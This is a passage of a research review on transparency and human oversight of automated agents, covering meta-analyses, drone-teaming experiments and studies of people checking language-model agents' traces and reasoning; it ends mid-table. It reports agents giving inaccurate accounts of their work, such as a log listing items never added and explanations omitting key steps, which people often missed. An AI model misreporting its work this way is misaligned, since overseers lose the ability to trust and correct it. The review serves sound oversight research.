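Two earlier reviews examined whether experiments supported the models designers use to decide what to display. Each covered only five experiments, and two experiments appeared in both.

Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft (2020) focused on the SAT model and Lyons's model. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, Bhaskara's team found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately, and weaker evidence that it improves situation awareness. The team also saw a possible increase in workload, because participants' pupils widened in one experiment. More transparency did not consistently improve performance.

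In *A Review of Transparency (Seeing-into) Models*, Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson (2020) compared four models, including one based on observability, predictability and directability. They concluded that attempts to validate the models were largely incomplete or inconclusive. Researchers had also interpreted the levels of the SAT model differently.

Findings on displaying uncertainty, for example, were inconsistent. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), an Australian defence report, describes one experiment in which participants trusted an agent more only when it displayed its uncertainty. In another, they trusted it more when it displayed its reasoning, but adding uncertainty brought no such gain. Participants in one study found the system more usable when it displayed its reasoning and uncertainty, while in another, uncertainty made it seem less usable. Designers can't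 draw a general rule from these results, and with five studies, the differences could come from the displays, the tasks or chance.

### Two meta-analyses with different answers

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) found clear benefits from transparency in a meta-analysis of 81 studies. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, which Wickens co-wrote, summarises them as a large improvement in accuracy and a medium improvement in speed. People also had better situation awareness and depended more on the automation. The analysis covered both normal operation and automation failures.

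Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. She included only randomised controlled trials in which people faced uncertainty and could be harmed by relying on the automation. The trials also had to disclose information about the automation and fit one of her planned comparisons. Of the 46 eligible experiments, 30 measured task performance.

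In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi analyzed ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Rajabiyazdi then separated experiments that added one type of information to a display from those that added two, or more than two. For example, a display might already show an agent's status, and the experiment would test what happened when it also showed the agent's reasons.

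Her method helps to explain what this result means. She first expressed each study's result as an effect size, Cohen's d:

d = (average score with transparency − average score without) / standard deviation of the scores

By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. She then averaged the effects with a random-effects model, which assumes that transparency helps more in some settings than in others. Each study receives a weight:

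weight = 1 / (v + τ²)

Here v is the study's sampling error, which is smaller in larger studies, and τ² is how much the true effect varies between studies.

Suppose ten studies, each with 20 people per group, give an average d of 0.3. For studies of this size, the sampling variance v is about 0.1, and suppose the between-study variance τ² is 0.15. The 95% confidence interval for the average then runs from about −0.01 to 0.61. Since this includes zero, the researcher can't conclude that transparency helps on average. But the interval also includes a moderate benefit, so the researcher can't conclude that transparency doesn't help either.

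With 40 such studies, the interval for the average effect would narrow to between 0.15 and 0.45. The average benefit would then be clear, but a designer still wouldn't know what to expect from the next system. Rajabiyazdi also raises this question and answers it with a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting is likely to fall. In the 40-study example, the prediction interval would run from about −0.5 to 1.1, so transparency would help on average but could still do harm in a particular control room.

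Sargent's team had far more studies, but that probably doesn't fully explain the different results. If the true average effect in Rajabiyazdi's ten studies were 0.8, ten studies should have been enough to detect it, unless the effects varied enormously.

The choice of studies and comparisons seems a more likely cause. Sargent and her colleagues counted several kinds of help as transparency, including the raw data behind the advice, ratings of the automation's confidence and instructions about how its algorithm works. Adding a full explanation to a bare recommendation should have a larger effect than adding one item to an already informative display. The outcomes also differed, as Sargent's team separated accuracy from speed, while Rajabiyazdi analysed task performance more broadly. If a display made people more accurate but slower, a combined measure would show less benefit than accuracy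 alone.

Journals may also be more willing to publish experiments in which transparency worked, which would inflate any average of published results. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed this bias or the quality of the studies, and she could not include some experiments because they reported incomplete data. To find out where transparency helps, she divided the ten studies by how many tasks participants had to do at once, but this left groups of two, two and six studies.

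Rajabiyazdi concludes that there is little evidence for transparency as a general design principle. In her own experiment, she gave 24 chemical engineering students a machine-learning system's predictions about worn hydraulic parts, and likewise found no evidence that showing the reasons for those predictions improved the students' decisions, trust or workload. Her conclusion is a reasonable warning to designers who expect any added explanation to help, but it is weaker evidence against a particular display that experiments have tested in the job it is meant for.

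A narrower 2025 synthesis by Tatasciore and colleagues avoids much of the problem of comparing unlike displays because it combines their own experiments, which all used versions of one task, choosing between uncrewed vehicles. High transparency made people's use of advice more accurate, shortened their decisions, lowered their reported workload and raised their trust. The newest experiments had shown no significant gain in accuracy by themselves, so the combined analysis found a benefit that single studies can miss.

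The benefit is probably not large. The team planned the first of these new experiments expecting an effect of 0.43, based on their earlier results. The combined analysis covers only one kind of task, in which the operator has all the information needed to check the agent.

### How much the machine does, and whether teaming helps

How well people work with machines depends on several things besides transparency, including how much of the job the machine does. A 2014 human-factors meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. A system that recommends an action has a higher degree of automation than one that only analyses information, and a system that also carries out the action has a higher degree still.

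Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each one and calculated how closely performance followed the degree of automation. A score of 1 means performance always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell. The average was 0.51 for routine work, −0.34 when the automation failed and people had to take over, and −0.29 for situation awareness.

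The trade-off was steeper in experiments where the higher degree of automation began to choose actions as well as analyse information. The average for routine work rose to 0.68 and the average for taking over fell to −0.90, although the second figure seems to come from only two studies. People may keep track of a situation better when they have to choose what to do about it.

This suggests that transparency matters most for agents that choose and act, because their operators lose the awareness that comes from making the choices. It doesn't show that a display can restore that awareness. The researchers looked for signs that clearer displays reduced the trade-off and found none, but they had too few studies to rule out an effect. They recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever taking over after a failure is a serious concern.

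In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) reports a meta-analysis of systems that shift work between person and machine as conditions change. It found that these systems reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. Because this result concerns how work is divided, it can't show how much the operator needs to see when the division changes.

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Transparency experiments usually compare one display with another, so they can show an improvement even if the person or the AI would have done better alone.

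The average from the 106 experiments doesn't show whether better displays would change that result. It is also of little use for evaluating a team in which one operator supervises several aircraft because nobody could fly them all by hand. The useful comparison for such a team is with the same team using a different display or dividing the work differently.

### What the averages hide

Transparency experiments can give participants very different information. In one study that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, a robot reported that it saw an obstacle and was turning away from it. The more transparent version added that it was turning to avoid a collision. This didn't improve participants' situation awareness, as might be expected, since most people could have guessed the reason. In the drone studies, an aircraft could tell its operator that it was able to follow its flight path but needed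 someone to control its altitude and speed. The operator then knew what to do, and situation awareness improved. Averaging the two effects would not help a designer decide what either message should say.

The average effect of transparency on accuracy also depends on how often the experimenters made the agent wrong. Suppose an operator accepts 80% of right advice and rejects 60% of wrong advice. A new display makes them more likely to accept any advice, so they accept 90% of right advice but reject only 50% of wrong advice. If the agent is right 80 times in 100, correct decisions rise from 76 to 82. If it is right only 40 times in 100, they fall from 68 to 66. The same change in the operator would count in a meta-analysis as a benefit in the first case and a harm in the second. This is a particular concern because Sargent's team found that transparency makes people depend more on automation.

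Results on situation awareness are just as hard to average, because the nine studies that measured it, out of 17 in van de Merwe's review, used different methods. In a study of helicopter crews working with drones, transparency improved participants' scores on tests of what they knew about the situation, but not their ratings of their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that such ratings may partly measure confidence.

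Rajabiyazdi's eligible outcomes were task performance, trust, workload, situation awareness and reliance. None of these directly shows whether an operator can predict the agent. Situation-awareness questions about the future may not concern the agent's next move, as in the RoboLeader experiments. Van de Merwe and colleagues also found no eligible experiments based on the model that treats observability, predictability and directability as separate requirements. To measure whether operators can predict an agent, researchers could pause a mission before the aircraft turns, ask the operator where it will go, and compare the answer with where it goes.

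## Experiments on directing agents and keeping goals shared

An operator who correctly predicts where an aircraft will go may still be unable to change its course. For example, an aircraft watching the road for a convoy might be due to turn away in four minutes but accept new orders only at its next waypoint, five minutes ahead. A clearer display might save the operator thirty seconds of reading, but the convoy would still lose its lookout. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) wanted designers to build in both observability and directability from the start.

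A plan can also be clear and easy to change but still serve the wrong goal. An operator who keeps overriding an aircraft that ranks its fuel reserve above watching the road needs a way to change that ranking. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes plans for such a control on the Autonomous Squad Member, the robot that travels with soldiers. The robot's display already showed what the robot inferred the soldiers were doing, and the designers intended to let soldiers change the priority of the robot's constraints. They left testing this control to a later study.

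### The "Ten Challenges"

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), Klein, Woods and colleagues describe what people do when they work together and ask what a machine would need to take part. They start from a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to keep the work coordinated and prevent it from breaking down. The agreement may require partners to relax their own short-term aims for the sake of the joint work, as drivers with different destinations do when they let each other merge.

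Joint work then requires mutual predictability, directability and common ground. Because predictability is mutual, the aircraft must also be able to predict what the operator will do. If the operator tends to move the convoy early, an aircraft that plans around the official departure time will arrive late.

Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that partners share and know they share. It can fail without either side noticing. For example, the operator may assume the aircraft has the convoy's new departure time when it is still planning around the old one. Klein and colleagues describe people guarding against this by acknowledging a signal, repeating back what they took it to mean and showing that they are preparing to act on it. An aircraft that replies "received" has only acknowledged the message. If it replies that it will stay over the road until 14:20 and then refuel, the operator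 can check whether it has the right departure time.

Several of the ten challenges require the agent to make its status and intentions obvious, interpret signals from its teammates, negotiate over goals, help direct attention and limit the effort that coordination takes. These aims can conflict. An agent that adapts to its operator's habits may become harder to predict, and operators may then hesitate to change their own for fear of confusing it. The paper lists research problems and offers no experimental evidence that an agent meeting all ten challenges would be a better teammate.

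### Working out who depends on whom

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turned these general requirements into a method for designing an interface. The designer breaks a job into steps, identifies the abilities each step needs, and asks who could perform the step and who could help. A performer may be able to do the whole step, do it unreliably, do it only with assistance, or not do it at all. A helper's assistance may be necessary, may make the result more reliable or efficient, or may be impossible.

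IHMC (2017), the Florida institute where several of the team worked, separates required dependencies from opportunistic ones. Work with a required dependency cannot go ahead without the other party, while work with an opportunistic dependency can, but help would improve it.

The table applies this analysis to an aircraft that may have to leave the road because of an obstacle.

| Step | Aircraft as performer | Operator as helper | What the interface needs |
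|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the obstacle | Can do it, but sometimes mistakes smoke for an obstacle | Can make it more reliable by checking the camera | The camera image, with the suspected obstacle marked |
| Decide whether the convoy can go unwatched | Cannot do it, because it doesn't know the convoy's schedule | Necessary | A question to the operator before the aircraft leaves, and a default if nobody answers |
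| Choose a detour | Can do it | Can improve it by ruling out areas the aircraft doesn't know about | The proposed route before the turn, and a way to mark areas as closed |
| Fly the detour | Can do it | Cannot help | The aircraft's position, and a way to recall it |

*Coactive Design* groups such needs under observability, predictability and directability. Detecting the obstacle mainly requires observability, since the operator has to see what the aircraft's sensors picked up. Choosing the detour requires both predictability and directability, because a preview is of little use if the operator can't mark an area as closed.

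The analysis also shows where more explanation would be wasted. The operator can't help fly the detour, so a running commentary on the aircraft's control surfaces would only take up attention. Explaining the aircraft's reasoning also can't settle whether the convoy may go unwatched, because the operator has the information needed to decide that.

The designer then repeats the exercise with the operator as the main performer. For example, the operator might draw the detour by hand while the aircraft checks that it has enough fuel. If the interface supports both arrangements, the team can switch when one of them fails. But the ratings are the designer's judgements. A designer who wrongly believes that the aircraft detects obstacles perfectly will leave out the camera image, and the method will not reveal the mistake.

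### Experiments with machine teammates

*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir, Cooke and colleagues, 2018) tested an agent that had to exchange information with people as well as do its own job. Teams of three flew a simulated drone and photographed targets, communicating by text. Each team had a pilot, a navigator who planned the route and a photographer who operated the camera. The photographer needed a suitable altitude and speed for each picture, which the pilot could set only within limits the navigator supplied.

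The researchers compared 30 teams, ten in each of three conditions. The pilot was a computer model of human cognition in the first condition, a participant new to the task in the second, and an experimenter trained to coordinate well in the third. The experimenter asked for information and passed it on at the right times.

Over whole missions, the teams with the synthetic pilot scored about as well as the teams with a novice human pilot, but processed individual targets less efficiently. The teams with the expert pilot did best. The synthetic pilot could fly the aircraft and answer messages, but it was poor at anticipating what its teammates needed, so they often had to ask. In a related analysis, Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2017) found that teams with the synthetic pilot volunteered less information than all-human teams, and that teams whose members volunteered more tended to have better situation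 awareness and perform better.

That association doesn't prove that volunteering information caused the better results, since capable teams may both volunteer more information and perform better. The expert pilot's success is stronger evidence, though that pilot also knew the task better than a novice did. In practice, a drone that volunteers information would tell its operator about a closed road before the convoy sets off, instead of only when asked.

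In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) varied how much the agents decided for themselves. They analysed data from 41 people, who each worked with four simulated drones on four five-minute missions. The drones photographed people on the ground, and the team had to label them as friendly, neutral or enemy. At the end, the participant chose a route free of enemies for a convoy. The drones missed two targets on each mission. They also mislabelled two more, except in the manual condition, where they did no labelling.

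In that condition, participants labelled every photograph. In the advice condition, a drone suggested a label. In the consent condition, the drone filled in the label and the participant confirmed or changed it. In the veto condition, the drone labelled and filed the photograph without waiting, and the participant could change the label afterwards.

| Condition | Targets correctly identified | Workload score | Participants who chose a wrong route | Rated effectiveness, out of 5 |
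|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Consent | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 | 4.1 |
| Veto | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 | 3.7 |

Participants were significantly better at identification and had lower workload in the consent and veto conditions than in the manual or advice conditions. In the veto condition, however, they left the most labelling mistakes uncorrected and found fewer of the targets that the drones had missed. Rebensky and colleagues conclude that in tasks like this, agents should do the preparatory work and people should make the final decision.

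Much of the improvement in the table may have come from saving participants a few seconds per photograph. They had the same authority in the advice and consent conditions, because nothing was final until they confirmed it. The main difference was that the drone filled in the label for them. The route results are consistent with the paper's recommendation, but they are based on seven wrong choices in total.

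Supervision also added little in the veto condition. If the score covers all 26 targets, a participant who did nothing would have scored about 85%, so the average participant corrected only about one of the drones' four errors. The drones flew themselves throughout, so the experiment tested people's authority over labels and can't show whether they would have redirected a straying drone in time.

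Sharing a goal may not be enough for people and agents to work well together. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. All players receive the same score, so they share a goal. Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had 29 people play with two agents, one that followed rules written by its programmers and one that had learned to play by reinforcement learning. The participants were not told which was which.

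The teams' scores did not differ significantly between the two agents, but participants clearly preferred the rule-based one. They rated it higher on nearly all the questions about trust, teamwork and how well they could understand it. A hint in Hanabi is useful only if the partner works out why the player gave it, so an agent that ignores familiar conventions can seem to be working against the team. Both agents shared the participants' goals, but participants could apparently recognise this more easily in the rule-based one.

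Preference is also a poor guide to performance. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which people preferred warmer agents as teammates, although an agent's competence better predicted how well the task went. An organisation that chose drones by asking operators which they enjoyed working with might not get the ones that kept convoys safest. Operators' preferences may still matter, because they may switch off a capable agent they dislike.

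### Planning with a language-model agent

People with no training as operators now face these questions when they work with language-model agents. These agents use a language model to choose a series of actions, which they carry out with software tools or by operating a computer. Users can state a goal in ordinary language, but such requests leave out a lot.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of directing Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Suppose someone asks it to buy tickets for local museums. With co-planning, the user edits the plan before the agent starts, for example to make it use the museums' own websites instead of resellers. With action approval, the agent stops before an irreversible step, such as paying, and waits for permission. With takeover, the user operates the browser directly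 when the agent has trouble.

In co-planning, the user has to foresee problems before the agent has looked at any websites. The user can rule out resellers at this point, but can't know that the museum will be closed on the chosen day. Co-planning works best for preferences and limits the user already has in mind.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how much it helps to let people edit an agent's plan or oversee its actions. The 248 participants used an agent built on the now outdated GPT-3.5 for six simulated tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip. Depending on their group, they could edit the agent's plan, approve or correct each action, do both, or do neither. Half of the agent's original plans were flawed.

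After seeing or editing each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted their trust as appropriate if they trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. On average, trust was appropriate about 50% of the time in all four groups. Someone who trusted every original plan would also have scored 50%, and most participants came close to trusting them all. Between 75% and 97% of each group judged appropriately on the three tasks with sound plans, compared with between 3% and 27% on the three with flawed plans.

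The measure makes people's judgment look somewhat worse than it was. In the credit-card task, the agent's flawed plan still led to a correct result for 78% of the participants who couldn't intervene. Expecting the plan to work was reasonable, but the measure counted that expectation as misplaced trust.

The effect of editing a plan depended on whether the original was correct. The original currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step. None of the participants who could not edit this plan got a correct result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could. The original alarm plan was correct, and editing made it worse. Success fell from 95% to 75% when the agent ran the plan automatically, and from 89% to 82% when participants supervised each action.

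For the trip, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Checking the plan more carefully could not have caught this error, because the agent made it after planning. Approving each action raised success from 6% to 23% among people who had not edited the plan. Participants who took part in both stages reported greater mental effort.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes how developers who use coding agents anticipate particular mistakes and configure the agent to prevent them, then revise its plans and suggest solutions before it begins. To do this, they need to know how the agent tends to fail, as an experienced drone operator might know to forbid a steep climb with a full load. Most of He's participants were using their agent for the first time, so they probably lacked this knowledge.

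### Approving actions and taking over

Approval prompts require less foresight from the user than co-planning does, but the user has to judge each action on the information available when the prompt appears. The agent also has to recognise which actions need approval. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of an assistant that may reschedule a routine appointment but should ask before cancelling an important meeting. Asking about every action burdens the user, and asking achieves little when the user lacks the time or background to judge.

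*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the controls to the stakes. An agent might read a web page freely, but preview a bank transfer and wait for approval. The paper also recommends drafts, dry runs and other reversible steps where possible. If an agent moves a file to the recycle bin by mistake, the user can restore it an hour later, even if they weren't ready to answer a prompt at the time.

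Where to put the prompts matters too. If an agent makes a mistake on 5% of its steps, about 40% of ten-step tasks will contain at least one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites research in which users preferred to confirm intermediate steps because an early error could otherwise spread and force them to start again. But one software practitioner interviewed for the paper complained that following an agent too closely turned the user into "more of a maintainer of AI". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests grouping related actions into a single review, which offers a compromise.

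A system's accuracy can lead people to underestimate how much human attention it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The paper also cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

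Takeover is the most demanding for the user, who must notice the problem, work out what the agent has already done and finish the task. Communication between user and agent can fail in either direction. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that in Collaborative Gym, a benchmark in which people and agents work on tasks together, 65% of the cases with real users contained communication errors. People and agents working together still produced better results than agents working alone.

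In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants try four whole strategies, rather than single controls, on live websites. The strategies differed in how users delegated work and how closely they stayed involved. The choice of strategy affected how often users encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but users did not become correspondingly better at stopping the rest.

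This can still be a large improvement. Suppose an agent takes 20 harmful actions in 100 tasks and its user stops a quarter of them, leaving 15. If agreeing on a plan cuts the harmful actions to 10 and the user still stops a quarter, seven or eight remain. That is half as many, although the user is no better at supervising. In a safety-critical job, however, the remaining actions may be the ones nobody foresaw when making the plan.

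### Whether control or noticing comes first

Some of this evidence suggests that designers should worry about control before explanation. The crew at Nagoya, for example, knew which mode was active but couldn't get out of it. Limits that a user sets in advance can work even when nobody is watching the agent or understands what it is doing. For instance, an agent with no access to a bank account can't make a bad payment.

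People can also use a stop control without knowing exactly what is wrong. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as terms hidden from view. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised the agent. They often avoided the designs by ending the task when the agent behaved unexpectedly, which left the job undone. Similarly, an operator who recalled every aircraft that behaved unexpectedly would have few left over the road.

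The opposing argument is that a control does nothing until someone decides to use it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that users must find and define a problem before they can correct it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people who used a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. When a mistake caused a visible failure, participants readily identified the faulty work. When code with a hidden defect passed the available checks, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. They could investigate further, but many ran only general checks that could not have revealed the defect.

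Both arguments describe part of the same sequence:

P(problem averted) = P(noticed in time) × P(sound correction chosen) × P(correction takes effect in time)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose a user notices 40% of problems, chooses a sound correction for 80% of those, and has controls that work in time for 90% of those corrections. The user averts about 29% of problems. Perfect controls would raise this only to 32%, while doubling the rate of noticing would raise it to 58%. Now suppose an operator notices 80% of problems and chooses sound corrections at the same rate, but the aircraft responds in time to only 30% of them. The operator averts about 19% of problems. Perfect noticing would raise this only to 24%, while an aircraft that responded in time to 90% of sound corrections would raise it to 58%.

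Users of coding agents seem closer to the first case, since they can usually stop the agent or undo its changes but often don't know that they should. An operator whose aircraft takes orders only at waypoints is closer to the second. Whether explanation or control should take priority depends on the system. A designer can find out which is weaker by recording when operators notice a problem, what they order and when the order takes effect.

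Operators can get better at noticing problems without longer explanations from the agent. Dissanayake's participants responded to failed checks, which were independent of the agent's own account of its work. A separate fuel gauge or second camera could give a drone's operator a similar check, which would still be useful if the drone's stated reason for turning were wrong.

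## Experiments on people reading the plans and reasoning of language-model agents

In most of the experiments on displays of reasoning, researchers wrote the explanations themselves and matched each one to the agent's decision. A language-model agent instead writes its own explanations, which are fluent and long. One model produced several hundred words of reasoning before answering a single exam question. Few users will read all of that, and those who do cannot assume it reflects how the model reached its answer.

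The trace is the record of plans, reasoning text and actions that an agent's interface shows to its user. Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent that lets users edit its plan and approve its actions, has a typical one. If someone asks how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits, the trace starts with the request and a plan, such as finding both prices and comparing them. Under each step, the agent lists every action and its reason for taking it, often with a link to a screenshot. The user can collapse a step to a summary, and the final answer appears at the end.

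In the SAT model, the plan and actions belong to level 1 and the reasons to level 2. The trace contains little level 3 information because it mostly records what the agent has already done.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) observe in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic give users what seem to be summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself.

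A trace could help a reader predict what the agent will do or notice its mistakes, but it could also just make the reader more confident. For example, an operator who reads that a drone is flying around a storm may correctly predict its next turn, fail to notice that the weather report is from yesterday, and feel confident in both the prediction and the report.

### Finding mistakes in a finished run

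Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. In one study, participants ran three tasks at once, to encourage the multitasking people do when an agent is slow. The tasks were to add a pizza to a restaurant order, list the tuna appetisers on a recipe website, and work out the savings at the aquarium.

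Excluding the runs that timed out or broke down, the person and the agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine attempts, the appetisers in five of ten, and the aquarium in ten of twelve.

The mistakes were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two people noticed, one of whom happened to be watching at the right moment.

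In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items added to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have revealed the mistake, which was visible only in the browser.

Nine of the 12 participants found the text, screenshots or plans too long, repetitive or hard to follow. Several had doubts about what the agent was doing but decided not to check. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website, but said "I'm just gonna trust it."

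For their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface to make mistakes easier to find. Alongside the trace, it listed the requirements for a correct answer, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. It also listed the agent's assumptions. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using this interface for four and the ordinary trace for the other four.

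When people caught a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace (Hedges' g = −0.65, an effect size like Cohen's d but corrected for small samples). Across all answers, the difference was much smaller, with averages of 221 seconds for the new interface and 233 for the ordinary trace (g = −0.29).

Accuracy hardly changed. People judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface (37 of 48) and 73% with the ordinary trace (35 of 48), a difference of g = 0.18. The averages in the paper imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the gain came from rejecting no right answers with the new interface, compared with two with the ordinary trace.

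People who missed an error were more confident with the new interface than with the ordinary trace, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 (g = 0.85). With the ordinary trace, people were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong answer (3.6) than when they accepted a right one (5.0), and a user who feels unsure may look again. With the new interface, confidence was about the same for wrong answers (4.8) and right ones (4.7), so low confidence was no longer a sign of an error.

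The green ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers added them by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as complete still got a tick. One participant complained that a tick made the system seem "100% confident".

With 12 participants, all these effects are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new interface could have made people moderately worse at judging answers or much better. The interval for the time people took to catch an error also includes zero. The interval for confidence in missed errors, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero. That comparison treats the 11 missed errors with each interface as independent, although the same person could have missed several, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

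The studies are therefore more useful for showing how people miss errors than for measuring how much an interface helps. Participants in the final study could also browse the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which would reduce any difference between the two interfaces.

Programmers have an advantage because they can run an agent's work as well as read about it, but the 36 people in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues often missed defects that the available checks did not catch. Each participant worked on Python tasks in which the agent produced correct code, code with a silent defect, or code that visibly failed. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they typed and clicked, and their heart signals. They compared how careful participants felt with what those participants did and found.

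The people who missed silent defects had not necessarily skipped the checking. Some even produced evidence of the defect and misread it.

The same team had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools, who described how their checking lapsed. One checked an assistant's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing well. Another began checking more carefully after the AI cited an article that did not exist. A long exchange with an agent was not a sign of care either, since, as one interviewee pointed out, the user's replies may be little more than "yes", "no" and a request to fix something.

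These accounts fit the experiment, in which people noticed visible failures but not silent ones. A user whose agent rarely fails visibly will have few reminders to check its work.

### Why a sensible process persuades people

Before building their final interface, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three shorter displays on 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the multitasking study. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A citation display gave a brief written justification with links to screenshots. A specification display listed requirements and assumptions and became the basis of the final interface.

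Participants correctly judged 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 with the citations and 15 with the specification. They took longest with the specification, nearly nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the other two. Each display had its own three questions, which may explain some of the difference.

Six of the 12 participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. But a good plan can still produce a wrong answer. Finding both prices and comparing them is the right way to work out the savings at the aquarium, but the result will be wrong if one of the prices is a guess. A flowchart shows these steps but may not show that a price was guessed. In the trip-planning task in the experiment by He and colleagues, the plan was also sound, and the agent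 went wrong while carrying it out.

The process was sometimes useful, though. Six participants referred to it when they found an error or decided that the evidence was insufficient. On a question about a recommendation from reviewers with children, one participant noticed that no step checked whether a reviewer had a child. People also struggled when the display left the process out. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Eight participants ranked the displays by how well each supported checking, and the full trace came first on average, although participants liked it least overall.

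The participant who noticed the missing check knew what the process ought to include. Without that knowledge, missing steps are hard to spot, as Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in a much larger experiment, *Critical or Compliant?*. They showed 800 people one moral scenario each, with a picture and a short text. A model judged the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable and gave its reasoning. They either left the reasoning intact or planted an error in it, then asked participants whether it contained a factual or logical error.

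| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Trust in the model, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.2 |
| Important step left out | 39.4% | 2.9 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 2.3 |
| Invented detail added | 66.3% | 2.2 |

To notice an omission, the reader has to work out what should have been there, whereas a contradiction or an invented detail is visible in the text. Even the 39% may be too high, since about one person in six reported an error in reasoning that had none. But Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating.

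Omissions were also the most common error in reasoning that models produced without tampering. Park and colleagues used one language model to assess reasoning from six models, including itself, and people checked a sample of its assessments. Between 56% and 68% of each model's explanations left out something important.

Having another model check the explanations would not solve this. When asked to find the planted errors, the six models caught 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions. Telling a model to look for missing steps raised the share of omissions it caught to 90%, but it then also reported errors in half of the intact explanations. Users would probably start to ignore that many false alarms.

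Park and colleagues also varied the wording, using words like "might" and "perhaps" in some explanations and "definitely" and "clear" in others. Participants reported errors in 50% of the hedged explanations and 41% of the confident ones, although their trust in the model was almost the same. The researchers assigned the wording at random, so a confident tone was no evidence of sound reasoning. These percentages seem to include the intact explanations, so confident wording may have prevented some false alarms as well as hidden real errors.

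Participants who reported a planted error rated their trust at 2.0 on average, while those who missed one rated it at 3.1, close to the 3.2 for intact reasoning. This suggests that people respond sensibly to the errors they notice, and that the main difficulty is noticing them. But participants answered the question about errors before rating their trust, so reporting an error may have led them to give a lower rating. People who already distrusted the model may also have looked harder for mistakes.

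### Accepting right answers and wrong ones

A display can also persuade people without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. To test for this, Palod and colleagues recruited people who had finished high school, because they wanted readers who could follow an argument but not easily check it. Each person saw a model's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

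The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer from the model DeepSeek R1. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, arguments for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards.

The last column of the table gives d′, a measure of how well people tell correct from incorrect, calculated here from the two acceptance rates.

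| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
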